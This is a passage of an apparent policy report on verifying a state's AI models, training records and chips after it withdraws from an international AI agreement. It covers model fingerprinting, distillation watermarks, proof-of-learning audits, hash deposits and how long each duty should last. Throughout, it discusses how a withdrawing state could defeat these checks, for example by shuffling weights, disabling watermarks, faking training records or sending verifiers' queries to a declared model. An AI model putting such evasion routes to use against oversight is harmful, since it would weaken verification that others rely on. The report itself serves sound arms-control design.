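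A withdrawing state that expected this test could defeat it by shuffling the units. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test, which compares two sets of internal signals that a developer would have to shuffle together. It again separated all the related pairs from the 141 unrelated ones, and it still worked after the researchers replaced individual layers of a model and trained them from scratch. Unlike the first test, it has no mathematical guarantee about false alarms. A state with good engineers might also disguise a model in a way the researchers did not try.

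Other ways of comparing weights are less reliable after further training. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that two existing similarity scores fell clearly for some models after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset. The paper's method, which tracks how a model carries out its computation, gave scores close to 1 for every fine-tuned model tested.

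This evidence is encouraging for a survival clause if the withdrawing state has published the suspect model or lets verifiers examine it. Verifiers could then compare that model with the reference copy. If the state keeps the model on its own servers, verifiers can examine only its answers.

### Identifying a model from its answers

The simplest test of behaviour is to compare two models' answers to the same questions. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version that counts how often both models produce the same next token, then checks whether they agree more often than unrelated models with similar abilities. Such comparisons can mislead. Zhu and colleagues found that CodeLlama, a descendant of Llama 2 that specialises in programming, produced outputs less similar to Llama 2's than two unrelated models did.

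A developer can also plant a fingerprint by training a model to give an unusual answer to a secret question. *KinGuard* (2026) tested several planted fingerprints by fine-tuning the models on datasets of 6,000 to 52,000 examples. One older type disappeared entirely and another became unreliable. The paper's new method did better, and it also identified nearly every model after it was merged with another. A treaty body would have to persuade members to plant such fingerprints in their models, and a withdrawing state that knew about them could try to remove them with further training.

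*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test whether one model descends from another without planting anything beforehand. Models memorize text from late in their training slightly better than text from earlier. If developers shuffled a covered model's training data at random, and a suspect model predicts the later parts of that data better than the earlier parts, this is strong evidence that one model descends from the other. The verifier needs the order of the training data, which the state would have to preserve, and the probabilities that the suspect model assigns to passages from it. The researchers could also estimate those probabilities from a service that returned only text.

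Researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of two families of open models, with 1 billion to 12 billion weights each. In all but six cases, the test of the model's origin gave a p-value of 10⁻⁸ or lower. The three weakest results in one family came from models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, so their developers had hidden the origin only by damaging the model.

The signal fades slowly with further training. Kuditipudi and colleagues still got a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰ for a model that had trained on another 544 billion tokens after the stretch of data they used for the test. For another model, with 2.3 trillion further tokens, they got a p-value below 10⁻⁴, but this took queries totalling 256 million tokens. A state that had left the agreement would probably notice that much traffic from one customer, so verifiers would have to spread it over many accounts and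 several weeks.

Verifiers who could see only text that the leaver had published, and could not query the model, would do much worse. One method that Kuditipudi and colleagues tried needed several hundred thousand tokens of text. Another needed only a few hundred, but the researchers had to retrain part of the original model several times, and in small-scale trials the method stopped working after modest fine-tuning.

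The same approach could help check whether a service runs the model its owner declared. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that the developers of one widely used research model had apparently trained it on a different version of a dataset from the one in its documentation (p = 10⁻⁶⁰). For a leaver's service, though, a positive result would show only that the model was related to the declared one, so a copy with its safeguards removed would also pass. Verifiers could look for such changes by putting the same questions to the service and the sealed reference copy and comparing the answers.

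The withdrawing state could also recognise the verifiers' questions and send them to the declared model while giving other users a different one. Verifiers could make this harder by using anonymous accounts. Testing a public service cannot reveal which models the state runs only for itself.

### Detecting training on outputs

A state that withdraws could also use a covered model to generate training data for a new one, which developers call distillation. The new model takes no weights from the old one, so Zhu and colleagues treat the two as independent, and their tests would not link them.

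A developer can make a student traceable by watermarking the teacher, using a secret key to steer its random choices between likely next words. *TextSeal* (2026) showed that students trained on the watermarked text pick up a detectable trace of the key. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) introduced a more sensitive test for this trace. The test calculates how training a small separate model on the suspect's answers would change that model, removes the changes that answers from ordinary models would also cause, and compares the rest with the effect of text written under the true key. It then repeats the comparison with 999 decoy keys that the teacher never used. If the true key matches better than all the decoys, the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 1,000.

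Chang and colleagues applied this to 1,200 student models trained on one teacher model's solutions to mathematical problems. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, they detected 79 per cent of the students when each word choice depended on the key and one preceding token, and 45 per cent when it depended on the key and three preceding tokens. The best earlier method detected 29 and 1.3 per cent respectively. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026), which marks the teacher's outputs in another way, detected 55 per cent of students without any false alarms in its most realistic test, compared with 24 per cent for an older watermark.

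In Chang and colleagues' experiments, neither compressing the student nor training it further by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) removed the trace. Further training on ordinary text made the trace harder to detect from the student's answers, but it remained easy to find in the weights.

All of this research assumes that the teacher model's owner wants to catch anyone who copies it. After a withdrawal, the departing state owns the teacher and may be the one copying it, so it could switch off the watermark before generating any training material. Watermarks would still help to identify foreign companies that had copied a covered model through its public service, or student models trained on text the covered model generated before the withdrawal.

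Rawat and colleagues identify a student model's teacher without a watermark. They measure how well the student predicts each possible teacher's outputs, and subtract how well an earlier version of the same student predicted them. The teacher with the largest improvement is the likely source. They trained 24 students from three teachers and kept the 19 that had improved. The method identified the right teacher from four candidates for all 19. Without the comparison to an earlier version, it was right in at most 29 per cent of cases, about the same as guessing.

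That experiment tested whether the method could identify which teacher a student model had, which is easier than determining whether it had one. The method also assumes a single teacher and needs the probabilities the student assigns to text, which a former member's service might not reveal. Verifiers might hold an earlier version of a model family that began during membership, but the former member could start a new family of which they held no version.

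These error rates are too high for an automatic penalty. If verifiers tested 50 innocent models at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, they would have about a 5 per cent chance of wrongly accusing the leaver at least once. If they detected 45 per cent of student models, they would miss more than half of real breaches. A positive result could instead entitle them to ask for the suspect model's training data, and the leaver would face a penalty only if the data confirmed the breach or it refused to produce the data. The stricter limits, including the ban on release, would be easier to enforce if they applied only to covered models and to derived models that inherit their weights.

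## Keeping training records and compute logs

If a test suggests that a former member has copied or retrained a covered model, verifiers will want to know how that state made the suspect model. The training records show this, but the state may hold the only copy. These records are also the main evidence of any breach during its membership.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) worked out how one government could use such records to check another's training runs. The idea builds on proof-of-learning, a method that Jia and colleagues designed in 2021 to settle who owned a model. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) built and tested tools for checking which data a developer had used. Both 2023 papers assume that the developer is still subject to inspection. Extending the method to a state that has withdrawn is a proposal,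 as are the rules suggested below.

### What the leaver would have to keep

To repeat part of a training run, a verifier needs everything that determined its result. Shavit lists the settings (including the random seed), the training data in the order the model saw them, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals. The verifier also needs the code and the exact software versions.

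Restarting a training run requires more than the weights. Training software normally also keeps running averages of recent changes to each weight and uses them to decide the next change. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) restores these averages, the position in the data and the state of the random number generator before repeating a step. A developer that had saved only the weights could fail the check even if its record was honest.

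A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes 2 terabytes (TB), so 100 copies take 200 TB. A checkpoint that can be used to restart training is larger. It might hold a four-byte copy of each weight and two four-byte averages per weight, or 12 TB in all. A hundred of these checkpoints take 1,200 TB, which fits on 40 hard drives of 30 TB each. Those drives cost little compared with thousands of AI chips, so storage costs are a weak reason for a government that has just bought the chips to delete its checkpoints.

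A data identifier gives a file's name and fingerprint, which can be used to confirm that a file is the right one but can't replace it. Someone therefore has to keep the text as well, which might take 60 TB for 15 trillion tokens at four bytes each. If a court orders the developer to delete personal or copyrighted material, nobody can then repeat the training segments that used it. The agreement should require the developer to report such deletions when they happen, so that it can't invent them later.

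A compute log lets verifiers check how a data centre's chips were used. Suppose a declared data centre has 10,000 H100s, which provide 300,000 chip-days in a 30-day month, but its log lists jobs for only 240,000. At 40 per cent of theoretical speed, the missing 60,000 chip-days could have supplied about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the cap in the MIRI draft. The chips may have been idle, and power readings from that month would help show whether they were.

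An operator could falsify an ordinary log, so Shavit proposes that the chips help write the log. At random moments, a chip's built-in software would save a fingerprint of the weights in the chip's memory, and the operator would later have to produce a training record that accounted for that fingerprint. Many chips already in use lack the security features this needs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* places the logging on the network cables instead. The verifier would receive fingerprints of all traffic entering and leaving the site, while the operator would keep the traffic itself for as long as the agreement required. An optical splitter would give the operator a copy of what the verifier receives, so the operator could confirm that it contains only fingerprints. Nobody has tested the full design, but it would suit an agreement with a survival clause,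 because verifiers would already have the fingerprints when a state withdrew.

### From a log entry to a repeated calculation

Suppose verifiers begin to suspect in 2032 that a former member broke the rules in 2030. They would work from the chips towards the model:

1. They compare the compute log with the register of declared chips and look for jobs that are missing, too long or wrongly described.
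2. They ask for the training record of a suspicious job and check its files against the fingerprints that the state deposited as a member.
3. They choose segments of the run at random, each running from one checkpoint to the next.
4. They load the first checkpoint of each segment onto a computer that both sides trust, and repeat the training with the recorded code and data.
5. They compare the result with the next saved checkpoint.

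They should also confirm that each segment starts where the previous one ended, and that the last one ends at the declared model. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) points out that a trainer could otherwise submit segments from one run and the finished model from another.

The former member does not have to show its secrets to the inspectors. Under Shavit's proposal, it first hands over only fingerprints of its files. It later brings the files themselves to a trusted cluster with no outside connections, which reports whether the record is genuine and whether the run followed the rules. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that this arrangement may be hard to secure in practice, since the files could be as sensitive to a government as the location of its nuclear weapons. A former member might agree to use a cluster on its own territory or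 in a neutral country, but probably not one in a rival country.

Random sampling works for segments as it does for chips. If 5 per cent of a long run's segments are false, repeating 60 of them has about a 95 per cent chance of exposing at least one, because 0.95⁶⁰ is about 0.046. However, this is cheap only if the segments are short, which requires many checkpoints. For the trillion-parameter model:

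| Checkpoints kept | Storage | Share of the run in 60 segments |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 1,200 TB | 60% |
| 1,000 | 12,000 TB | 6% |
| 10,000 | 120,000 TB | 0.6% |

With 100 checkpoints, repeating 45 segments would be enough for the same confidence, but that is still nearly half the training. A thousand checkpoints looks like a reasonable compromise. 1,000 H100s could repeat 6 per cent of a 10²⁵ FLOP run in about 17 days.

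If the former member disputes a mismatch, the two sides can trace it to a single training step using the method in *Verde* (2025). They find the first checkpoint where their results differ, rerun only the stretch leading up to it, and save more closely spaced checkpoints within that stretch. They repeat this until they have isolated one step. With 100 checkpoints at each stage, each party repeats less than 1.1 per cent of the original run. The former member has to take part, so the method is more useful when that state wants to clear its name than when it is stalling.

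### What researchers have broken and improved

Researchers soon found ways to beat the original proof-of-learning. Nguyen and colleagues recount that an attacker could construct a false record that passed the check, using fewer resources than honest training requires. Choi and colleagues developed defences against the attacks published by 2023. One of these derives the random seed from the dataset's fingerprint, and the seed fixes both the starting weights and the order of the data. If a developer changes one item in the declared dataset, the whole order changes and no longer matches the checkpoints.

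Choi and colleagues also found that a model is unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on. A verifier can therefore test whether each checkpoint is unusually good at predicting the data recorded as coming just before it. The new tests require about 1.3 per cent of the computation used in the original training. In an experiment with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, they exposed a record that joined two different training runs. The methods do not catch small additions of undeclared data, and they do not apply to reinforcement learning, where the data don't exist until the model generates them. The second limitation is serious because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning in the later stages of training.

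Nguyen and colleagues tested random rechecking on models with at most 500,000 parameters. When a tenth of a run was fake, theory predicted that at most 35 per cent of such runs would pass a check of ten segments. In the tests, between 31 and 49 per cent passed. The theoretical limit holds only if the trainer commits to the whole run before learning which segments the verifier will choose, because a trainer who saw the choices early could fake the rest. If a run were still under way when the state withdrew, the state would have to commit to the completed part before verifiers chose any segments from it.

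Two runs of the same training may also give different results even when nobody cheats, because computers round numbers and different chips add them in different orders. *Hawkeye* (2026) gives an example in which one Nvidia chip returns 0 and another returns 0.0020 for the same calculation. Verifiers can allow for small differences, but that leaves room for cheating. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' tests, a partly faked segment passed because the tolerance was loose.

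Two papers from 2026 show that training can be repeated exactly. Xia and colleagues repeated 2,100 training steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every result matched to the last bit. Making the runs repeatable and recording them slowed training of the 7-billion-parameter model by 13 to 50 per cent. The method requires matching chips and software, and the tests covered only fine-tuning that trained a small set of added weights.

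In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a whole model with 1.6 billion parameters so that anyone can repeat any step on Nvidia chips, ordinary processors or Apple computers. They published a fingerprint for every step and a checkpoint for every hundredth step. Training took about five times as long as an optimised run. At that rate, a run planned for 58 days would take more than nine months, a delay few governments would accept for their most important models.

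For an agreement, the cheaper approach is probably better, provided that verifiers keep some chips of each type the members use. The verifiers would have to maintain these chips for as long as the records last, perhaps after the manufacturer has stopped supporting them. Xia and colleagues note that *Hawkeye* can reproduce Nvidia's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor, which may eventually remove the need for old chips.

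Verifiers could in principle avoid repeating any calculations by using zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove mathematically that it did a calculation without revealing the inputs. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) consider these usually too slow. They cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters, a hundred-thousandth the size of a trillion-parameter model. Their own method writes a linked chain of fingerprints during training and repeats a few randomly chosen steps. On models of up to 2 billion parameters, it slowed training by at most 19 per cent. But the practical version depends on a disguised program and assumes that the trainer cannot copy or alter it, which a government with skilled hackers might be able to do.

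### Depositing fingerprints before exit

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, or fingerprint, typically 32 bytes long. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same fingerprint. The fingerprints of 100 checkpoints take 3,200 bytes, so every member could hold a full set. A developer can also combine them into a single fingerprint for the run, as *OVIG* (2026) does, and later prove that any one checkpoint was included.

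Suppose a state trains a model in June 2030, deposits the fingerprints that month, and leaves the agreement on 1 January 2031. If it edits the training data in 2032 to remove a forbidden dataset, the edited file will not match the deposited fingerprint. Without a deposit made before it left, verifiers would have nothing to compare with any records the state produced.

A deposit on the last day of membership would be little better, because the state would have had months to prepare a false record. Shavit expects that a government might use more computation on a fake than on the real run. It could, for example, train a harmless model and present that model's records instead. Members should therefore deposit fingerprints throughout each run, perhaps within a week of saving each checkpoint. The state would then have to produce the fake while its chips were busy with the real training, and the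 compute log would have to account for both.

Computing the fingerprints took Donaghy and colleagues about six seconds per step, which cut their training speed by 22 per cent, though they expect to remove nearly all of this slowdown by doing the work on the AI chips. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) already does the work on the chips, by dividing the weights into pieces and hashing the pieces in parallel. An agreement that required fingerprints only when a developer saved a checkpoint would slow training much less.

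A rival could identify an easily guessed file, such as a public dataset, by hashing likely candidates and checking for a match. To prevent this, Xia and colleagues add a secret random number to each record before hashing it. The obligation to keep records would have to cover these numbers too, or the state could later make the deposit useless by claiming to have lost them.

A deposit proves only that a file is unchanged, so verifiers still need to repeat some of the training to check that the file was accurate when deposited. To guard against destruction, the agreement could require two copies of each file at separate sites and treat a missing file as a breach unless the state could show that an accident had destroyed both. Shavit likewise treats a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit. A state with something serious to hide might still destroy its files or refuse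 to cooperate, because it would rather be suspected than give verifiers proof.

The safest course is to do the most important checks during the notice period. Verifiers could draw 60 segments from each of the largest runs, repeat as many as time allowed, and put the starting checkpoints of the remaining segments in sealed storage. For the trillion-parameter model, all 60 starting checkpoints would take only 720 TB. If a segment can be repeated exactly, verifiers would not need its end checkpoint, because they could compare their result with the deposited fingerprint.

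### South Africa's records and Iran's recordings

South Africa shows how much old records can establish when a state wants others to believe it. It joined the NPT in July 1991, after secretly dismantling six nuclear weapons, and the IAEA had to find out whether it had declared all its highly enriched uranium. Inspectors had not monitored the enrichment plant while it made that uranium, so they used its operating records to calculate how much it could have produced. The early calculations did not balance, but after more work the agency concluded that the declared amounts were consistent with what the plant could have made.

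President F. W. de Klerk revealed South Africa's nuclear weapons programme in March 1993. By then the government had destroyed the weapon designs, but inspectors could still use other records to trace the uranium sent to the weapons manufacturer and returned. Under an AI agreement, a state that had to delete a dangerous model could similarly keep the compute log, the settings and the fingerprints, which would show what it had trained without preserving the model. The comparison is limited because South Africa gave inspectors wide access and they could also measure the uranium, whereas deleting a model's weights leaves nothing comparable to measure.

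In February 2021 Iran stopped giving the IAEA the recordings from cameras that monitored parts of its nuclear programme under the 2015 nuclear deal. The cameras kept running under a temporary arrangement, and Iran promised to hand over the recordings if the United States lifted its sanctions. The United States did not lift them, and Iran kept the recordings. After sabotage at a centrifuge workshop in June 2021, inspectors could not recover the storage unit from a destroyed camera. A year later Iran removed 27 cameras.

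The IAEA eventually reported that it had lost track of how many centrifuges and key centrifuge parts Iran had made, and that it could not recover this information. Iran was a member of the NPT throughout, and a state that had left an AI agreement would have even less reason to hand over the only copy of its training records and compute logs without asking for something in return.

### Who should hold the files

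The developer can keep the records most cheaply because it already has the files and the staff who understand them. But it may go bankrupt, change owners or face government pressure to delete them. The withdrawing state's government could prevent accidental loss more easily than a company, but it has the strongest motive to destroy the records. If either were the only custodian, the other members would depend on it to keep the records and hand them over, as the IAEA depended on Iran.

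Giving everything to the inspectorate would solve that problem, but checkpoints contain usable weights, so a spy who copied the archive would have the leaver's best models. The leaver might prefer that a neutral third state hold the archive. However, that state might not stay neutral if the records must be kept for many years, and few countries could protect the archive from the intelligence services that would want it.

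Encryption reduces how much anyone has to trust the custodian. The withdrawing state could encrypt the files and divide the key into five parts, any three of which would open them. It would hold one part, the inspectorate another, and three neutral states one each. If the withdrawing state withheld its part, the inspectorate could still open the files with the help of two neutral states. A copy of the encrypted files would still have to be stored outside the withdrawing state's territory, because otherwise that state could destroy the only copy.

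Different records need different arrangements. Fingerprints are tiny and reveal little, so every member should have them. Compute logs, code and settings could be stored abroad in encrypted form. Most checkpoints could stay with the developer under seal, and only those that verifiers selected during the notice period would be encrypted and copied abroad. The withdrawing state could still destroy most of its checkpoints, but not the copies of the sample chosen to test them. The MIRI draft's ban on removing data from a training facility would need an exception for these copies.

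### How long existing rules require records to last

Domestic laws already require companies to keep some records about AI and advanced technology for years:

| Rule | What the company must keep | How long |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical documentation | 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatically generated logs | At least 6 months |
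| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Model documentation, including older versions | 10 years after the model goes on the market |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Safety protocols and test records | While the developer deploys the model, plus 5 years |
| US Export Administration Regulations | Records of exports and related transactions | 5 years, usually from the end of the transaction |

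The EU code is voluntary, and for general-purpose models the EU AI Act sets the ten-year period only for the EU representatives of foreign developers. New York later rewrote its act along the lines of California's SB 53, which requires developers to keep only the unredacted versions of safety documents they published with redactions, for a flat five years.

None of these rules requires a developer to keep checkpoints that would let someone repeat the training. The EU documentation describes a model's design, data and training computation, which would help a verifier understand a record but not test it. The six-month minimum applies to logs of how a system behaves in use, and would be far too short for compute logs. A state with a twelve-month notice period could announce its withdrawal and lawfully delete half a year of logs before it left.

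The starting date also needs to change. The EU periods begin when a product goes on the market, but a government may never release the model that worries other states most. An AI agreement could instead start the period on the date of withdrawal for every record that already exists.

Another rule in the US export regulations is worth copying. Once an agency has requested a record, the company may not destroy it without that agency's written permission, even after the five-year retention period ends. A similar rule would stop a withdrawing state from delaying its answer to a verifier's request until the period ran out and then destroying the records.

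## Setting how long each duty lasts

Each of the four duties needs its own term. Training records stay useful as evidence for years, but rivals can soon match most models, so a period long enough for retaining records would be much too long for limiting a model. The lengths worked out here are illustrations and would change if negotiators changed the stated assumptions.

### When a limit on an old model stops mattering

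A limit on a covered model is useful only while others can't match the model. Suppose the leaver trained it with *C* FLOP, and a rival that the limit does not bind can spend *K* FLOP on one training run. Each year, algorithmic progress divides the computation needed for the same capability by *a*. After *t* years the rival needs *C*/*a*ᵗ FLOP, and it catches up when this falls to *K*. Solving for *t* gives:

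*t* = ln(*C*/*K*) / ln(*a*)

Suppose a member trained a medical model with 10²⁵ FLOP under an exemption. The MIRI draft caps ordinary runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, so *C*/*K* is 10. If *a* is 3, any member could train an equally capable model within the cap after 2.1 years. From then on, the limit would deny the state that withdrew a model that every member could lawfully have.

The right value of *K* depends on whose access the other members are worried about. If they are worried about the withdrawing state's own access, *K* may be so large that the limit achieves little. A state with 100,000 H100s could repeat a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in about three days at 40 per cent of the chips' theoretical speed, and nothing would forbid this once the training cap had ended. Limits on the state's own use therefore matter mainly when it has few chips, or when it can't replace the data or shared research that went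 into the model.

A ban on release guards against people with far less hardware. By the MIRI draft's estimate, 16 H100s, a cluster small enough to stay undeclared, could perform about 5 × 10²³ FLOP in a year. For the medical model, *C*/*K* is then 20 and the ban stays useful for longer. These illustrative results, in years, show how much depends on *a*:

| *C*/*K* | *a* = 2 | *a* = 3 | *a* = 6 | *a* = 16 | *a* = 60 |
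|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

The formula assumes that the rival's spending stays constant, which is reasonable for a member under a cap but not for an outside state buying chips. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year over the past decade. If *K* grew that fast and *a* were 3, the rival would close a tenfold gap in 0.9 years instead of 2.1.

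The withdrawing state can also improve its old model with little further training. Ansari notes that fine-tuning usually takes less than 1 per cent of the original training computation, and that letting a model work longer on each answer can raise its abilities with no further training. If such methods made the covered model equivalent to one trained with twice the computation, they would add about 0.6 years at *a* = 3, but they would add nothing if rivals could improve their own models in the same way.

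### The dispute over algorithmic progress

The most familiar estimate, a threefold yearly fall, comes from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and others, which used models from 2012 to 2023 and counted only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six, also from a 2024 study. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5 by working back from the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. That figure includes improvements from the later stages of training, but the paper's estimate of the effect of extra computation is based on only two model families.

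Other methods give higher rates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 tests. It measures how much capability rose with training computation alone within three generations of Meta's Llama models, and attributes the rest of the improvement at the frontier to better algorithms and data. On this basis, it estimates that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year. Each generation supplied only four models, and the estimate varied greatly with the generation used, from a factor of 4 with Llama 2 to a factor of 20 with Llama 3.1. The paper's full range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

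MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest of the main estimates. It takes a series of scores on a widely used index and looks for the least computation any developer needed to reach each one between 2023 and 2025. The computation needed fell 16-fold each year by the median trend and almost 60-fold by a weighted average. The paper's forecast for the following year is lower, at about 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

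In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic objected that the rates at individual scores ranged from about 2× to tens of thousands of times per year. The critic also argued that two models had made later ones look efficient because their developers had used computation wastefully. When the author removed both models, the average rate fell to 44× per year but the median stayed at 16×, and the critic withdrew that claim. The author and the critic ended up fairly close, since the critic also considered 3× per year too low for this kind of progress.

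Catch-up is the better measure for a survival clause because the limit on a model loses its purpose once others can reproduce what the model does, even by imitation. But part of the measured speed comes from developers training on the outputs of stronger models. If the withdrawing state kept its covered model private, rivals could not train on its outputs and would probably catch up more slowly.

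These estimates are still uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that their error ranges stretch from 1.1 to 300, largely because developers often don't disclose how much computation they used and tests become too easy within a year or two. It gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. Negotiators could reasonably plan for values between 3 and 16 and treat 60 as an outer limit. If *C*/*K* is 10, the range from 3 to 16 gives a term of between ten months and just over two years.

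### How a ban on research would lengthen the term

The time *t* is inversely proportional to ln(*a*). If a research ban cut *a* from 3 to its square root, about 1.7, the limit on the medical model would stay useful for 4.2 years instead of 2.1.

A training cap would probably not slow research much by itself. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half could have been developed under a cap equal to the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or under a cap of eight H100s. The count covers only published experiments, so it leaves out failed attempts, but researchers under a cap would also have tried harder to use less computation.

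A cap could still make those discoveries less valuable. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 came from the move to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and from a better balance between model size and data. Both save more computation in larger runs. In one comparison that Epoch AI describes, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If members can't make their runs larger, they may gain less from each new method. The evidence is thin at the sizes that matter, because the researchers ran experiments of up to 10¹⁸ FLOP and extrapolated to 10²³.

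*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) therefore argues that holding back AI for more than a few months would probably require restricting some research as well. Such a ban would bind only the remaining members. The departing state's researchers could resume work on better training methods, and if they published the results, every outside developer could use them.

The better the members had obeyed the ban, the longer the leaver's old models would stay ahead and the longer limits on them would seem justified. An agreement should therefore set a maximum term, so that a state's earlier compliance does not keep extending its duties.

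### Accounting lives and working lives of AI chips

For duties on data centres, the obvious length to borrow is a server's expected useful life, over which companies spread its cost in their accounts. In 2025 Alphabet and Microsoft used six years. Meta raised its figure to five and a half years from January 2025. Amazon cut its figure for some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development.

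In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, argued that these lives were too long for chips that Nvidia replaces with a better model every two or three years. He estimated that large technology companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia told analysts that its customers' figures of four to six years matched how long the chips stayed in use, and that A100s launched in 2020 were still in heavy use. Both had a financial stake, since Burry had bet against Nvidia's shares and Nvidia's customers would pay less for chips that lost their value quickly.

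Their dispute is about when a chip stops being worth its cost, which is a poor guide to when it stops working. A fully depreciated chip performs as many operations per second as it did when new. Microsoft rented out V100s, which Nvidia launched in 2017, until September 2025. A company may scrap such chips earlier because newer ones do more work with the same electricity. A government that could not buy newer chips, or had power to spare, would have good reason to keep old ones running.

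The best-known public figures on chip failures come from Meta's 54-day Llama 3 run. Meta attributed 148 of the 419 interruptions to faulty chips and 72 to the chips' memory. Those 220 faults affected at most about 1.3 per cent of the 16,384 chips. At the same rate, at most about 9 per cent would be affected over a year. The true rate of permanent failure may be lower, because operators can return some faulty chips to service after a reset or repair. The rate may also rise as chips age, which can't be measured from 54 days on a new cluster.

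If 9 per cent of the chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, 62 per cent would still work after five years and half after a little over seven. An inspection term based on physical wear would therefore be longer than the accounting lives that Burry considered too long.

### How much inspectors could still count

Inspections of declared data centres are likely to lose their value long before the chips wear out, because a state that has withdrawn and can buy more chips will put them elsewhere. Suppose that each year 9 per cent of the declared chips fail and the state's total computing power grows 2.5-fold. After *t* years, the declared chips provide (0.91/2.5)ᵗ of the total, which is 36 per cent after one year, 13 per cent after two and 5 per cent after three.

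The growth rate matters more than the failure rate. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that spending on computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while each dollar has bought about 1.5 times as much computing power as the year before. Together these would make computing power grow 3.75-fold. A leaver would probably grow more slowly if the remaining members refused to sell it chips. The table compares illustrative rates, with the same 9 per cent failing:

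| Yearly growth in the leaver's total computing power | Declared share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until the share falls to 10% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No new chips | 100% | 100% | 100% | Never |
| 1.5-fold | 61% | 37% | 22% | 4.6 years |
| 2.5-fold | 36% | 13% | 5% | 2.3 years |
| 3.75-fold | 24% | 6% | 1% | 1.6 years |

The 10 per cent line is a judgement. Below it, even if every declared chip disappeared, the other members' estimate of the leaver's strength would change by less than their likely error about its undeclared sites. A duty of two to three years would then be long enough for a leaver that could still buy or make chips.

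If a withdrawing state could not get new chips, inspectors would still see all its hardware, so inspections would be worth continuing for about five years. The weaker state would therefore face the longer duty, which may seem unfair at first. The agreement could let any withdrawing state end inspections early by proving that its declared chips had fallen below a tenth of its total. To prove this, the state would have to reveal how many chips it had elsewhere, and the other members would probably value that information more than another year of inspections.

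### Old models lose importance while old chips gain it

Algorithmic progress is a reason to make duties covering models shorter and duties covering chips longer, because it helps rivals match an old model and lets the owner of an old chip do more with it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, about 1,000 would have been enough in 2024.

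Chip failures offset only a small part of the gain from better algorithms. If a cluster loses 9 per cent of its chips each year while algorithms become three times as efficient, its effective capacity is multiplied each year by 0.91 × 3, or about 2.7. A state that withdrew with 100,000 chips would have about 75,000 working after three years, but those could do what would have taken about two million chips on the day it left. Effective capacity would shrink only if algorithms improved by less than about 10 per cent a year.

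This is true of running models as well as training them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) focuses mainly on how much work a chip can do with a finished model. It combines four sources into a central estimate of a 2.5-fold gain a year, with a range from about 1.5 to 7.5. At 2.5, the unreplaced cluster's output would still grow about 2.3-fold a year. Barnett (2026) points out that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so even a shrinking cluster could support many copies.

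Whether this justifies a longer inspection term depends on what the other members fear. If they fear losing a race, the leaver's old cluster matters less each year. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that hardware and algorithms together have been raising the frontier's effective computing power about tenfold a year, well above 2.7-fold. But the old cluster becomes more worrying with time if they fear that the leaver will build something dangerous, such as a model that helps design a pathogen.

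Members with the second fear could not name a year in which the old chips would become harmless, so their reasoning would support permanent inspections, which no state is likely to accept as a condition of leaving. Limiting inspections to five years for a departing state with no new chips is a political compromise, and the arithmetic shows only what the other members give up by accepting it.

### How late a breach may come to light

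Neither calculation suits training records, because the records concern the past. A record from 2030 can prove in 2038 that a state exceeded the cap, even if any laboratory can train a better model by then. The retention period should depend on how long breaches usually stay hidden.

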